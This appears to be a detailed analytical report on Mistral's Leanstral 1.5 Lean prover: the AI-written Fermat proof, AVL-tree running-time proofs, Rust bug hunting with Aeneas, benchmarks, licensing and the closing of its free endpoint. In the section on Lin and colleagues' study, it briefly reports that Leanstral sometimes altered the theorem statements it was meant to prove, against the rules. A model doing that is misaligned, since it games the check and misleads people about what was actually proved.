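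The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that stores theorem statements in a graph showing which ones depend on others. They used the graph to choose their next task. Before an agent started on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false ones early. On the fifth day, the estimate in the shared plan for finishing an important theorem by Barry Mazur was still one to three weeks, but the agents finished it that evening.

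People set some priorities but wrote no mathematics or Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. Kevin Buzzard reports in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof passed Comparator when he ran it himself and took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib.

Faithfulness was easy to establish for the final theorem. It is one line about whole numbers and powers, and Comparator confirmed that it matches the version already in mathlib. Once that statement is right, the 29,511 theorems beneath it can differ from their source papers, since the kernel still checks that each one is true and supports the next step. Most projects don't have this advantage, because their main theorem depends on definitions the model wrote.

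The intermediate theorems do matter to anyone who wants to reuse them. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared some of them with the papers behind the proof. One AI agent looked for differences between the papers and the code, and a second tried to refute the first agent's findings.

The most important example is the word "modular". The proof shows that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce an elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation) with impossible properties. A central step is showing that this curve is modular. The standard exposition, by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, defines "modular" geometrically. A curve is modular if, for example, there is a suitable map onto it from one of a family of special curves.

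The Lean definition compares numbers instead. For each prime p, counting the solutions of the curve's equation modulo p gives a number. The curve is modular in the Lean sense if these numbers match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function, at all but a limited set of primes. Mathematicians know how to get from one definition to the other, but Asher did not find that step in the Lean code. Anyone who needs the geometric map would first have to prove that it exists.

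The agents proved the theorems by Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs, and one definition applies only to curves that come from a supposed counterexample. Buzzard notes that the new argument works only for prime exponents of at least 17, and that an earlier formalisation by others covers the smaller ones. This is a sensible way to prove Fermat's theorem, but the general theorems would be more useful in a library.

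Asher found no mathematical error in the Lean code or the papers. The audit is limited because it covers only selected results and AI agents made the comparisons. But the second agent corrected some of the first one's reports, and each comparison gives the exact place in the paper and the code so that readers can check it.

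## Proving properties of programs and finding bugs

Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 mainly for mathematics, but its announcement also describes two uses on software. Leanstral proved a limit on how long operations on a common data structure can take, and it searched 57 open-source Rust repositories for bugs.

A proof about a program covers every input, including those that nobody has tested. Such proofs are still rare because they take so much work. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose proof took more than 20 person-years and, together with the specification, runs to about 480,000 lines. A model that could write most of such a proof would make verification practical for many more programs.

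### The running time of an AVL tree

A binary search tree keeps smaller entries to the left of each node and larger ones to the right. A search starts at the top and goes left or right at each node, so it visits at most one node per level. The number of levels is the tree's height. A million entries fit into 20 levels if the tree is as full as possible. But if a program inserts the numbers from 1 to a million in order and never rearranges the tree, each number ends up to the right of the one before, and the tree has a million levels.

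AVL trees, which Georgy Adelson-Velsky and Evgenii Landis published in 1962, prevent this by requiring the heights of each node's left and right subtrees to differ by at most one. Inserting 1, 2 and 3 in that order breaks this rule, because node 1 then has nothing on its left and two levels on its right. The program repairs the tree with a rotation, which puts 2 at the top and 1 and 3 below it. An insertion can require one of four kinds of repair, depending on where the tree has become too tall, and two of them are double rotations.

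Lean can prove what an ordinary function returns, but the function does not record how long it takes. A computation in the `TimeM` monad produces both a value and a number of steps. Barrett and colleagues describe `TimeM` as part of CSLib, a computer science library for Lean. The command `tick` adds a step without changing the value, and when one computation follows another, their steps add up. The announcement uses the name `TimeM` but does not specify whether Leanstral worked with CSLib's version.

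A search through a tree of integers could look like this:

```lean
def search (x : ℤ) : Tree → TimeM Bool
  | .leaf => return false
  | .node l y r => do
    tick
    if x = y then return true
    else if x < y then search x l
    else search x r
```

Here `l` and `r` are the left and right subtrees. The claim that a search takes at most one step per level is `(search x t).time ≤ height t`, and the proof is by induction on the tree. For an empty tree, both sides are 0. At a node, the search takes one step and may then continue in a subtree, where it takes at most one step per level by the induction hypothesis. The tree has at least one more level than that subtree, so the bound holds for the whole tree.

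Insertion is harder to analyse because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. The function inserts the entry into a subtree, compares the new heights and may then rotate. In Lean, this becomes a large nested expression that mixes the step counter with the program's decisions. Leanstral unfolded it layer by layer, went through all the rebalancing cases and proved that an insertion takes at most 48 steps per level plus a constant. Mistral AI calls this bound "almost tight". The run took 2.7 million tokens and 22 context compactions.

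The other part of the proof limits the height by the logarithm of the number of entries. The announcement doesn't give Leanstral's argument. The usual one starts from N(h), the smallest number of entries that an AVL tree of height h can have. One subtree below the top node must have height h − 1, and the balancing rule lets the other have height h − 2 at the least. Adding the top node gives:

```
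N(0) = 0,   N(1) = 1,   N(h) = N(h−1) + N(h−2) + 1
```

The next values are 2, 4, 7, 12 and 20, and each later value is roughly 1.6 times the one before. N(28) is 832,039 and N(29) is 1,346,268, so an AVL tree with a million entries has at most 28 levels. An insertion therefore takes at most 48 × 28 = 1,344 steps, plus the constant. Doubling the number of entries raises the maximum number of levels by one or two, which adds 48 to 96 steps to the limit.

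The figure of 1,344 steps combines Leanstral's bound with the tightest possible limit on the height, but Leanstral may have proved a looser height limit. For example, N(h) is more than twice N(h−2) from h = 3 on, so the height is at most 2 log₂(n + 1) for n entries. With a million entries, that allows up to 39 levels and 1,872 steps. With either limit, insertion takes O(log n) time, meaning at most a constant multiple of log n for large trees. Mistral AI reports the same result for deletion but doesn't give a number of steps per level.

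These bounds also depend on where the ticks are. Barrett and colleagues warn that people place them by hand and can make mistakes. If somebody deleted `tick` from the search above, Lean would accept a proof that searching takes no steps. The announcement does not define a step for Leanstral's implementation. In CSLib's merge sort, a step is one comparison, but 48 comparisons per level would be a lot, so Leanstral's implementation probably counts smaller operations.

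An insertion can meet the time limit and still be wrong, for example by discarding the tree and returning an empty one. CSLib's merge sort therefore comes with two theorems, one about the number of comparisons and one stating that the output is sorted and has the same entries as the input. For the AVL tree, the announcement mentions only theorems about time.

The mathematics is standard textbook material, but proofs about balanced trees are laborious in Lean. Dessertion (2025) asked for existing Lean code on the subject in *Proof of logarithmic depth for AVL trees?*, and Markus Himmel pointed to a different kind of balanced tree, added to Lean that same day, with "pretty hairy" proofs. Leanstral's proof is good evidence that the model can complete a long proof with many cases, but it is a single success that Mistral selected, so it doesn't show how often the model can do this.

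### Translating Rust with Aeneas

To search existing programs for bugs, Mistral first had to translate them into Lean. The programs were written in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents many memory errors, and a tool called Aeneas translated them. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes the process. Another tool, Charon, simplifies the compiler's internal version of the program, and Aeneas then turns the result into Lean functions. The translation does not need a model of the computer's memory because the compiler strictly controls which parts of a program may change a piece of data. For example, code that changes a list becomes a function that returns a new list.

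Each function that Aeneas translates returns `ok` with a value, `fail` if the Rust program would crash, or `div` if it would run forever.

The only bug the announcement describes was in varinteger, a library that stores small whole numbers in fewer bytes than large ones. It also stores negative numbers compactly by using zigzag encoding, which turns 0, −1, 1, −2 and 2 into 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, as docs.rs' *Module zigzag* shows for another library. The program decodes an even number by halving it. It can decode an odd one by adding 1, halving the result and changing the sign, so 3 becomes 4, then 2, then −2.

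The announcement quotes only the expression `(value + 1)` from varinteger, but a decoder that follows this recipe looks like this in Rust:

```rust
fn decode(value: u64) -> i64 {
    if value % 2 == 0 {
        (value / 2) as i64
    } else {
        -(((value + 1) / 2) as i64)
    }
}
```

The type `u64` holds whole numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and `i64` holds signed ones from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1. In simplified notation, the odd case becomes the following in Lean:

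```lean
let next   ← value + 1
let half   ← next / 2
let signed ← toI64 half
negate signed
```

Each arrow marks a step that can fail, and if any step fails, the whole function fails. The addition fails when the sum doesn't fit into 64 bits.

People also use Aeneas for much more demanding work. According to slides from Lean (2026), its users include Google engineers who verify low-level Rust code. De Moura reports that Breitner used it for the proof about con-ron, the Rust version of his verified Lean checker.

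### Proving a property or its negation

Once the code is in Lean, Leanstral infers what the programmer intended and writes properties that the program should have. Mistral does not print the one it used for varinteger, but an obvious candidate is that the decoder always returns a number:

```lean
theorem decode_ok : ∀ v : U64, ∃ n : I64, decode v = ok n
```

Leanstral tries up to four times to prove each property. If every attempt fails, it tries up to four times to prove the negation. A proof of the negation means that the translated program violates the property.

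In this example, the proof gets stuck at the addition, which requires v + 1 to be less than 2⁶⁴. This is false only when v is 2⁶⁴ − 1 (18,446,744,073,709,551,615). To prove the negation, Leanstral only has to supply this number and let Lean compute that the function returns `fail`.

What happens in the Rust program depends on how the programmer builds it:

| | Result of decoding 2⁶⁴ − 1 |
|---|---|
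| Correct decoder | −9,223,372,036,854,775,808, which is −2⁶³ |
| Debug build | the program crashes |
| Release build | 0, with the decoder above |

Programmers normally test with debug builds, in which Rust checks for overflow. Release builds, which users run, skip this check by default for speed. Without it, the sum wraps around to 0, like a mileage counter that has run out of digits. Half of 0 is 0, so the decoder returns 0 without reporting an error.

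The bug is easy to fix. The program can halve the odd number first, rounding down, and then change the sign and subtract 1. For the largest input, this gives 2⁶³ − 1 and then −2⁶³, without overflow. Another library, whose source code is on docs.rs, avoids the addition by working on the bits directly, and its examples include the 32-bit version of this case.

### Eleven bugs in 47 warnings

The search flagged 47 violated properties in the 57 repositories. Eleven (23%) pointed to genuine bugs, five of which had not been reported on GitHub. A developer would need to read about four warnings to find a genuine bug and about nine to find a new one. That seems acceptable if each warning comes with a specific input to try, but the announcement doesn't describe what the warnings contained or how serious the other bugs were.

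A warning can be false even though the kernel has accepted the proof behind it. The proof shows that the translated code lacks a property, but somebody still has to decide whether the code was supposed to have it. A false warning could arise with `fold_step`, a function that Klaus and colleagues verified. It multiplies numbers smaller than a prime p, and they proved that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows as long as p² is less than 2⁶⁴. Without that condition, the claim is false for a large enough p. A model given only the function might leave the condition out, prove that the function can overflow and report a bug, even if the rest of the program never uses such a large prime.

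A violation can also be intentional. Programmers sometimes make a function crash on invalid input because continuing would be worse. The announcement does not break down the 36 false alarms by cause.

Inferring intentions from code can also hide bugs. Suppose a shop's program should take 10% off a price but takes off 1%. A model might infer from the code that 1% is the intended discount and prove that the program applies it correctly. Names and comments may reveal the mistake. The method is probably most reliable for properties that hardly depend on the programmer's intentions, for example that a function never crashes or that decoding reverses encoding.

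It also can't cover all of the code, because Aeneas handles only safe Rust, the part of the language in which all of the compiler's guarantees hold. The slides from Lean attribute about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software to unsafe code, where programmers can do things that the compiler doesn't check. Google's engineers are building a separate tool, Anneal, for such code. Klaus and colleagues also had trouble with some safe Rust, including functions written for many types at once and calls to outside libraries. In the announcement, Mistral does not say how it chose the 57 repositories or how much of each one Aeneas could translate.

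### Would an ordinary test have found the overflow?

Mistral describes the varinteger bug as one that "testing and fuzzing would typically miss". Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Programmers on Hacker News disputed Mistral's claim, arguing that careful testers try the largest and smallest values first and that good testing tools do so automatically. One wrote a round-trip test, which encodes numbers, decodes them and compares the results, and the test failed in less than a second. Another asked a general-purpose AI model to look for bugs in the source code without reading the GitHub issues, and the model found the same overflow.

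The round-trip test found a different bug. It crashed on 2⁶² with a multiplication error, evidently because the encoder doubles its input and 2⁶³ is too large for a signed 64-bit number. To reach the decoder's bug, the test would have to encode −2⁶³, which would probably crash the encoder too. The test showed that varinteger mishandles large numbers, but it might not have exposed the decoder's bug until somebody fixed the encoder. A one-line test running the decoder directly on its largest input would have exposed the bug immediately.

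Purely random inputs would almost never trigger the bug, since only one in 18 quintillion does. Klaus and colleagues also point out that fuzzing detects visible failures such as crashes, so it can miss a wrong number. Trail of Bits' *Detect Go's silent arithmetic bugs with go-panikint* (2025) describes a modified compiler for the programming language Go that makes programs crash on overflow. With this compiler, a fuzzer found a sum that overflowed when a user asked for a very distant page of results, so the program returned an empty list. Rust's debug builds already have this check, so a fuzzer that tries extreme values can find the varinteger bug rather easily.

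Mistral's claim is therefore too strong for this example. It is more plausible for bugs that depend on a rare value deep inside a program, because a tester can't enter that value directly.

The bug's novelty is also uncertain. About a week before the announcement, someone filed an identical issue in varinteger's GitHub repository from an account with almost no public information. They could have been someone at Mistral reporting Leanstral's discovery, or an outsider who found the bug independently. In either case, Mistral's count of unreported bugs could be correct if Mistral ran the search before the issue appeared.

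Varinteger is also not a demanding test. It has 94 lines of code and was last released in July 2018, according to lib.rs' *varinteger*. The same kind of mistake can be dangerous in other code. A security advisory in the Bytecode Alliance's chat archive describes an overflowing sum in a Rust library for handling blocks of memory. In release builds, the library could then record a block as larger than it was, and later operations could reach memory outside it.

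Proof has a clearer advantage over testing once the bug is fixed. A proof that the new decoder is correct covers all 2⁶⁴ inputs, while testing them at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. But such a proof doesn't cover the software the decoder runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzer found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

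### AEGIS: harder questions about small programs

Mistral's figures cover only the properties that Leanstral disproved. The announcement does not give the number it proved or the number it could neither prove nor disprove. Ganguly and colleagues found with AEGIS, the system that generated their statements about programs, that this last group can be large even for a much stronger prover.

In AEGIS, an AI agent solves programming puzzles in Rust, and Aeneas translates the solutions into Lean. The system then runs both versions on the same inputs and keeps a program only if the outputs match. Of 2,356 puzzles, 2,045 led to a program that passed every stage. The announcement mentions no such comparison for Mistral's translations.

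A second agent writes the statements to prove. It gets the puzzle's original description as well as the code, so it has to guess much less about the program's purpose than Leanstral did. It also writes some deliberately false statements, for example by leaving out a necessary condition. A separate agent then tries to prove or disprove each statement but can't change its wording.

Ganguly and colleagues sampled 2,000 of the 11,533 statements, leaving out the deliberately false ones and any that random testing had already refuted. EasyProver attempted 1,997 of them, with a half-hour limit for each. It proved 1,054 (52.7% of the sample) and disproved none, so some of the 943 it left open may be false.

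The success rate was 84.1% for statements about edge cases, such as an empty list, and 31.0% for explicit contracts, which state what a function requires and what it guarantees. It was also lower for hard puzzles (37.6%) than for easy ones (66.7%).

The same prover had settled 597 of 600 problems in NTP4VC, an existing benchmark from industrial software. AEGIS is difficult partly because computer integers have limited sizes. For example, the sum of two 64-bit numbers may not fit into 64 bits, even though their average always does. A proof about a program that computes the average by adding and then halving must therefore rule out overflow in the sum. Loops make this harder because the proof must show that every intermediate value stays within range in every iteration.

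Ganguly and colleagues did not test Leanstral on AEGIS. Leanstral would presumably prove fewer of the statements than EasyProver, which also solved 82 more Putnam problems. But a prover that fails to prove many true statements can still be good at finding bugs, because finding one counterexample is often much easier than proving a statement for all inputs.

AEGIS can also look for counterexamples by trying random inputs before it attempts a proof, whereas Leanstral makes four proof attempts before it tries to prove the negation. On the varinteger decoder, a quick test that included the extreme values could have made those four attempts unnecessary.

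### What engineers still did by hand

Klaus and colleagues worked very differently from Mistral. For an Ethereum Foundation project, they verified parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero, which produce cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct. They chose eight targets and decided themselves what properties each should satisfy. For `fold_step`, they took the definition from an existing Lean cryptography library and proved that the Rust function computes the same thing. A mismatch with an independent definition is much stronger evidence of a bug than a mismatch with a guess, but experts have to find or write that definition.

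Klaus and colleagues used two AI provers, Aleph and Harmonic's Aristotle. One target was a function that decides how far to shrink the data in the next round of a calculation by taking the smallest of up to three limits. They stated six theorems about it. In February 2026, Aleph proved two of them, that the result never exceeds the largest shrinkage allowed and that it never goes past the final size. Aleph first proved small lemmas about the program's `if` statements and then combined them. It also found that one of the theorems didn't need an assumption about the sizes. The other four theorems still had `sorry` in place of a proof when the paper appeared in May.

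The engineers found the provers reliable at splitting a proof into cases and at simple arithmetic. They still had to find the loop invariants themselves, which are statements that remain true after every round of a loop. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the entries read so far. The engineers also wrote the specifications and guided the provers through the harder algebra.

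This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because it rests on two completed theorems and some informal experiments. The provers have also improved since then. EasyProver proved many statements about translated programs, which often contain loops, so finding loop invariants probably needs less human help now.

Aeneas could not translate Plonky3's original `fold_matrix`, so before the proofs could start, the engineers wrote `fold_step`, a simpler version of its mathematical core. They describe the two as equivalent, but the Lean proof is about `fold_step` and would not reveal whether the rewriting introduced or removed a mistake.

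## What "for all" meant: licence, free access and its end

Mistral titled its July announcement "Proof Abundance for All". It published the model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence and let people use the model on its own servers for free. The weights are still free, but the hosted version was due to close on September 30, 2026, three months after it opened. Anyone who wants to use Leanstral now probably has to supply their own hardware.

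### What the licence allows

Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, lets anyone run Leanstral, modify it and sell products that include it, without paying Mistral or publishing the changes. A chip maker could train the model further on its own confidential proofs and keep the result private. The licence also covers any Mistral patents that the model would otherwise infringe, but a user who sues anyone for patent infringement over the model loses that protection.

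Most of the conditions apply to people who pass the model on. They have to include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence gives them no right to use Mistral's trademarks. It also excludes any warranty, so a company that ships a bug Leanstral missed can't normally hold Mistral liable.

Mistral can't withdraw these rights from people who follow the conditions. Even if it deleted the files from Hugging Face, anyone with a copy could keep using and sharing it.

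On the model card, Mistral AI adds that users must not infringe anyone else's rights, which the law already requires. In the announcement, Mistral calls the model "fully open-sourced" but offers no training data or training code, so outsiders can't rebuild Leanstral, though they can modify it.

### The conditions of free hosting

For people without a GPU server, the hosted copy was the practical way to try Leanstral. They needed a Mistral account, and the free plan was enough. They had to turn on "Enable Labs models" in the account's administration pages, create an API key (a password for programs) and install Vibe, Mistral's terminal tool. Three commands did the rest:

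```
/leanstall
exit
vibe --agent lean
```

The first command, typed inside Vibe, installs the Leanstral agent, and the last starts it. By default, Vibe requires the user's approval before the model can change a file. Adding `--yolo` turns this off, and the model card includes a warning to use it carefully.

"Labs" is Mistral's label for experimental models. Mistral AI's *Labs* describes them as available "for a limited amount of time" and advises against using them in production. Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, Labs models are free, but users can't opt out of data collection. Mistral can change the models at any time without announcing it or retire them with a month's notice.

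The rule on data was a serious drawback for some users. An obvious commercial use of Leanstral is checking code before release, but a company could not do this on the free endpoint without exposing the code to Mistral's data collection. The policy doesn't specify what Mistral collects or how it uses the data.

Unannounced updates are mainly a problem for research. The same model name could have referred to slightly different models in July and September. Researchers who want their results to be reproducible are better off with the published weights, which don't change.

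### From launch to retirement

Mistral AI opened the endpoint on June 30, and that day's changelog entry listed September 30 as its retirement date. The July 2 announcement invited readers to use "a free API endpoint" but did not mention the retirement date or the Labs rules. It also gave the endpoint's name as `leanstral-1-5`, without the `labs-` prefix that marks experimental models, so readers could not tell from the announcement alone that the free access was temporary.

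The next entry about Leanstral, on September 29, declared the model deprecated, meaning it still worked but was about to close, and confirmed that it would retire the next day. Mistral had met its own rule of one month's notice if the launch entry counts, but developers waiting for a deprecation notice had only one day.

On the same day, Mistral also deprecated a text-recognition model and an older model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and told their users what to switch to. It named no replacement for Leanstral 1.5 and gave no reason for closing it. By contrast, Mistral's page for the first Leanstral, which was online for 106 days, directs users to version 1.5.

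The changelog lists no newer version of Leanstral up to October 22. Mistral released Mistral Large 4, a general-purpose model, on October 6 and promised open weights for it, but its changelog entry doesn't mention Lean.

There may have been a version 1.5.1. Opper, which gives customers access to many providers' models through one account, says on its page *Labs Leanstral 1.5.1* that this version replaced the original endpoint and contains "refinements accumulated since the June 2026 debut", but doesn't name any. By early July, Opper was already using the title 1.5.1 above a description of plain 1.5. Mistral's changelog and its list of Labs models don't include 1.5.1. It could have been one of the unannounced updates that the Labs rules allow, or just a label in Opper's catalogue. Opper currently has no provider for the model, so nobody can try it there to find out.

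Mistral's pages conflict on whether the model has been retired. In late November, two months after the retirement date, its model page still listed Leanstral 1.5 as "deprecated" and being phased out. Under the lifecycle policy, a deprecated model still works, while requests to a retired one fail with a 404 error. The page is probably out of date, and anyone with an API key can check by sending a request.

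In August, a Mistral AI governance page listed Leanstral 1.5 as "Active", with no retirement date. The listing is weak evidence that the endpoint was still open, because the page also listed the first Leanstral as "Active", though its endpoint had closed in June.

### Running the weights on rented GPUs

Anyone who runs Leanstral needs room for its 119 GB of weights. A conversion by sahilchachra is meant to make the model work with Hugging Face's software. It uses two bytes per parameter instead of one and takes up about 238 GB, too much even for a B200, a recent Nvidia GPU with 183 GB of usable memory. The extra size doesn't improve accuracy, because the files store the same 8-bit values in 16 bits each. sahilchachra doesn't guarantee that the conversion works beyond 8,000 tokens, so it is a poor choice for long proofs.

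Four GPUs with 80 GB each would be enough for the four-way split in Mistral's model card, which doesn't specify a GPU type. Each would hold about 30 GB of weights. If a tenth of its memory goes to other uses, about 42 GB remain for the records of earlier tokens. A full session of 200,000 tokens needs about 4.6 GB, so about nine would fit at once, even if every GPU has to keep its own copy of each record.

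Rental prices vary a lot, but the bill for MiniMax's M1 training run gives a rough idea. It works out to $2.07 per hour for an H800, a GPU with 80 GB. At that price, four cost:

- $8.29 per hour
- about $200 per day
- about $6,050 per month

This is a price from 2025, and rents in late 2026 may be quite different. A rent twice as high would double every figure.

The cost of a proof depends on how many sessions share the server. A person who runs one session at a time pays the full $8.29 per hour, so a six-hour proof costs about $50. With nine sessions running, each costs 92 cents per hour, though each also runs more slowly. To match Mistral's estimate of about $4 per problem, the server would have to finish about two problems an hour. A research group with a long list of lemmas could reach that rate more easily than a programmer with an occasional question.

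Users who run their own server can keep using Vibe, since the model card includes a configuration file that connects it to a local copy of the model. The card also advises them to use Mistral's API if the model performs badly on their server, but that no longer helps if the endpoint closed as planned.

### Fitting Leanstral on a desktop

The licence allows modified copies, so volunteers have made smaller ones. mvid made a version for Apple computers, and sahilchachra made a 4-bit version for a single large GPU. The most ambitious is a 47 GB file, about 40% of the original size, which SEBK4C describes in *LEANSTRAL WHITEDWARF* as an early result of an unfinished project.

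SEBK4C's version is for a computer with two 24 GB graphics cards and 91 GB of ordinary memory. The parts of the network that every token uses go on the graphics cards. The main processor runs the experts, which make up most of the model, from ordinary memory. This works acceptably because each token needs only a few experts.

Two of the three matrices in each expert shrink to about 2 bits per weight. The third, which produces the expert's output, needs 4 to 6 bits. When SEBK4C limited it to 4 bits in every layer, the model still wrote sensible everyday English but produced invalid numbers instead of text on Lean. Anyone who compresses Leanstral therefore has to test it on proofs.

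With four attempts per problem, the small version solved 29 of 120 miniF2F problems, while the original weights solved 38. Some of that gap could be chance. The damage is clearer in their predictions, as the two versions agreed on the most likely next token only 79% of the time when given the same Lean text.

The score of 38 is surprising, because Mistral reported that Leanstral solved all of miniF2F. The original weights also solved only one of 60 Putnam problems in SEBK4C's test. The most likely explanation is that these attempts were much shorter than Mistral's, since Leanstral solved few Putnam problems in Mistral's own tests when its token budget was small. To reproduce the published scores, a user needs the harness and a lot of computation as well as the weights.

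On two RTX 4090 cards, the small version writes 33 tokens per second. The AVL proof used 2.7 million tokens, which would take almost 23 hours at that speed if the model had to write all of them. Some were probably files and error messages, which a model reads much faster than it writes. A hobbyist could therefore run Leanstral overnight on one hard proof, but eight long attempts at every problem would take too long.

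### Reception and outside use

Press coverage was favourable and mostly repeated Mistral's figures. i-SCOOP, a business technology site, wrote that Leanstral put formal verification within reach of every developer. In China, IT之家's *面向数学形式化证明* (2026) put the low cost of use in its headline. It repeated the comparison of $4 with more than $300 for Seed-Prover, without saying that the higher figure was Mistral's estimate.

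Programmers on Hacker News were more divided. Supporters liked Mistral's very cheap, narrow tools. One said $100 of credit pays for a year of document processing with Mistral's models. Another thought formal proof was a clever choice for a French company, because France has a long tradition in the field and the largest AI companies were not yet competing in it directly.

A sceptic replied that customers who come for a low price will leave as soon as someone offers a lower one. The objection applies even more to a free endpoint, which brings in no revenue. Others criticised the comparison with rival models that were about half a year old by then. One user asked for examples of good prompts, because small changes in wording can greatly affect the results of specialised models.

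OpenATP is a free program that runs different AI provers in the same way. Its author, who had added support for Leanstral 1.5, commented that, in their experience, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex still did better. The comment gives no scores, so it is weak evidence, but it comes from someone who had used all three.

Researchers have also used Leanstral. Moalla and colleagues ran it on 100 Putnam problems. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Riverside, used it on problems whose answer is not known in advance. One example is finding how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The Lean statement has a gap where the answer belongs. The prover receives eight candidate answers, picks one or proposes its own, and writes a proof for it.

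Lin and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters for this task and compared it with Leanstral, which had not been trained for it. Each model had five attempts per statement, and the correct answer was always among the candidates. Leanstral found an answer with a valid proof for 34.0% of the statements, and the small model did so for 35.7%, up from 8.1% before its training.

Leanstral did well for a model that had not been trained on the task, but it narrowly lost to a model with one-seventieth as many parameters. Some of its attempts failed because it changed the statement, which the rules forbade. It also had to write each proof in a single answer, without the feedback from Lean that it had during training. For a narrow, repetitive job, the result favours training a small open model, which is also much cheaper to run.

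### Are proofs abundant?

The first argument for Mistral's slogan is that users can afford failed attempts. If each attempt costs little and Lean rejects the bad ones, a user can try a hundred lemmas and keep the twenty that work. Users don't have to trust Mistral that a proof is correct, because the `lake check` command that de Moura describes lets anyone recheck a finished proof with several free kernels. The open weights also let users keep running the model after price rises or closures, such as the end of the hosted service.

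Checked proofs are valuable when AI produces mathematics faster than people can read it. According to the Xena Project, three of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October have already been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code.

"For all" is harder to defend. While Mistral's free endpoint was open, anyone with a laptop and a Mistral account could use Leanstral if they accepted the data rules. Now they need a powerful computer or about $200 a day for a rented server. People with neither can still pay for a cheap general-purpose model, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, to write proofs.

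Users also need to know some Lean. On Hacker News, a programmer with no experience of formal verification asked whether Leanstral could help check a program. Others replied that the programmer would have to understand the theorems, but not the proofs. One commenter had learned Lean from scratch in about six months with the help of AI and now did most of their programming in it. They found they could rely on proofs they didn't fully understand, as long as they understood the assumptions and the claim. This is much less than verification used to require, but six months is a long time for someone who only wants to check one program.

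Even experts have to decide what to prove. Ganguly and colleagues note that a verification task requires knowledge of programming, formal specification and theorem proving, and that existing benchmarks therefore contain only hundreds of tasks. Leanstral can suggest properties, as it did in the search for Rust bugs, but most of its warnings there were false alarms. A cheaper prover makes a good specification more useful, but writing one is still almost as hard.

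Somebody also has to review the statements, because some are wrong. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two, the statement must be faulty. In the problem about candies, the Lean version asked only for a number that divides 12, so both 3 and 6 had valid proofs. Lin and colleagues used their own provers to check for this fault in statements translated by three open models. They found a proof for 46% of the statements, and 5.4% of all the statements allowed two answers. About one in nine of the statements with a valid proof was therefore certainly wrong, and this test can't detect a faulty statement that allows only one answer.
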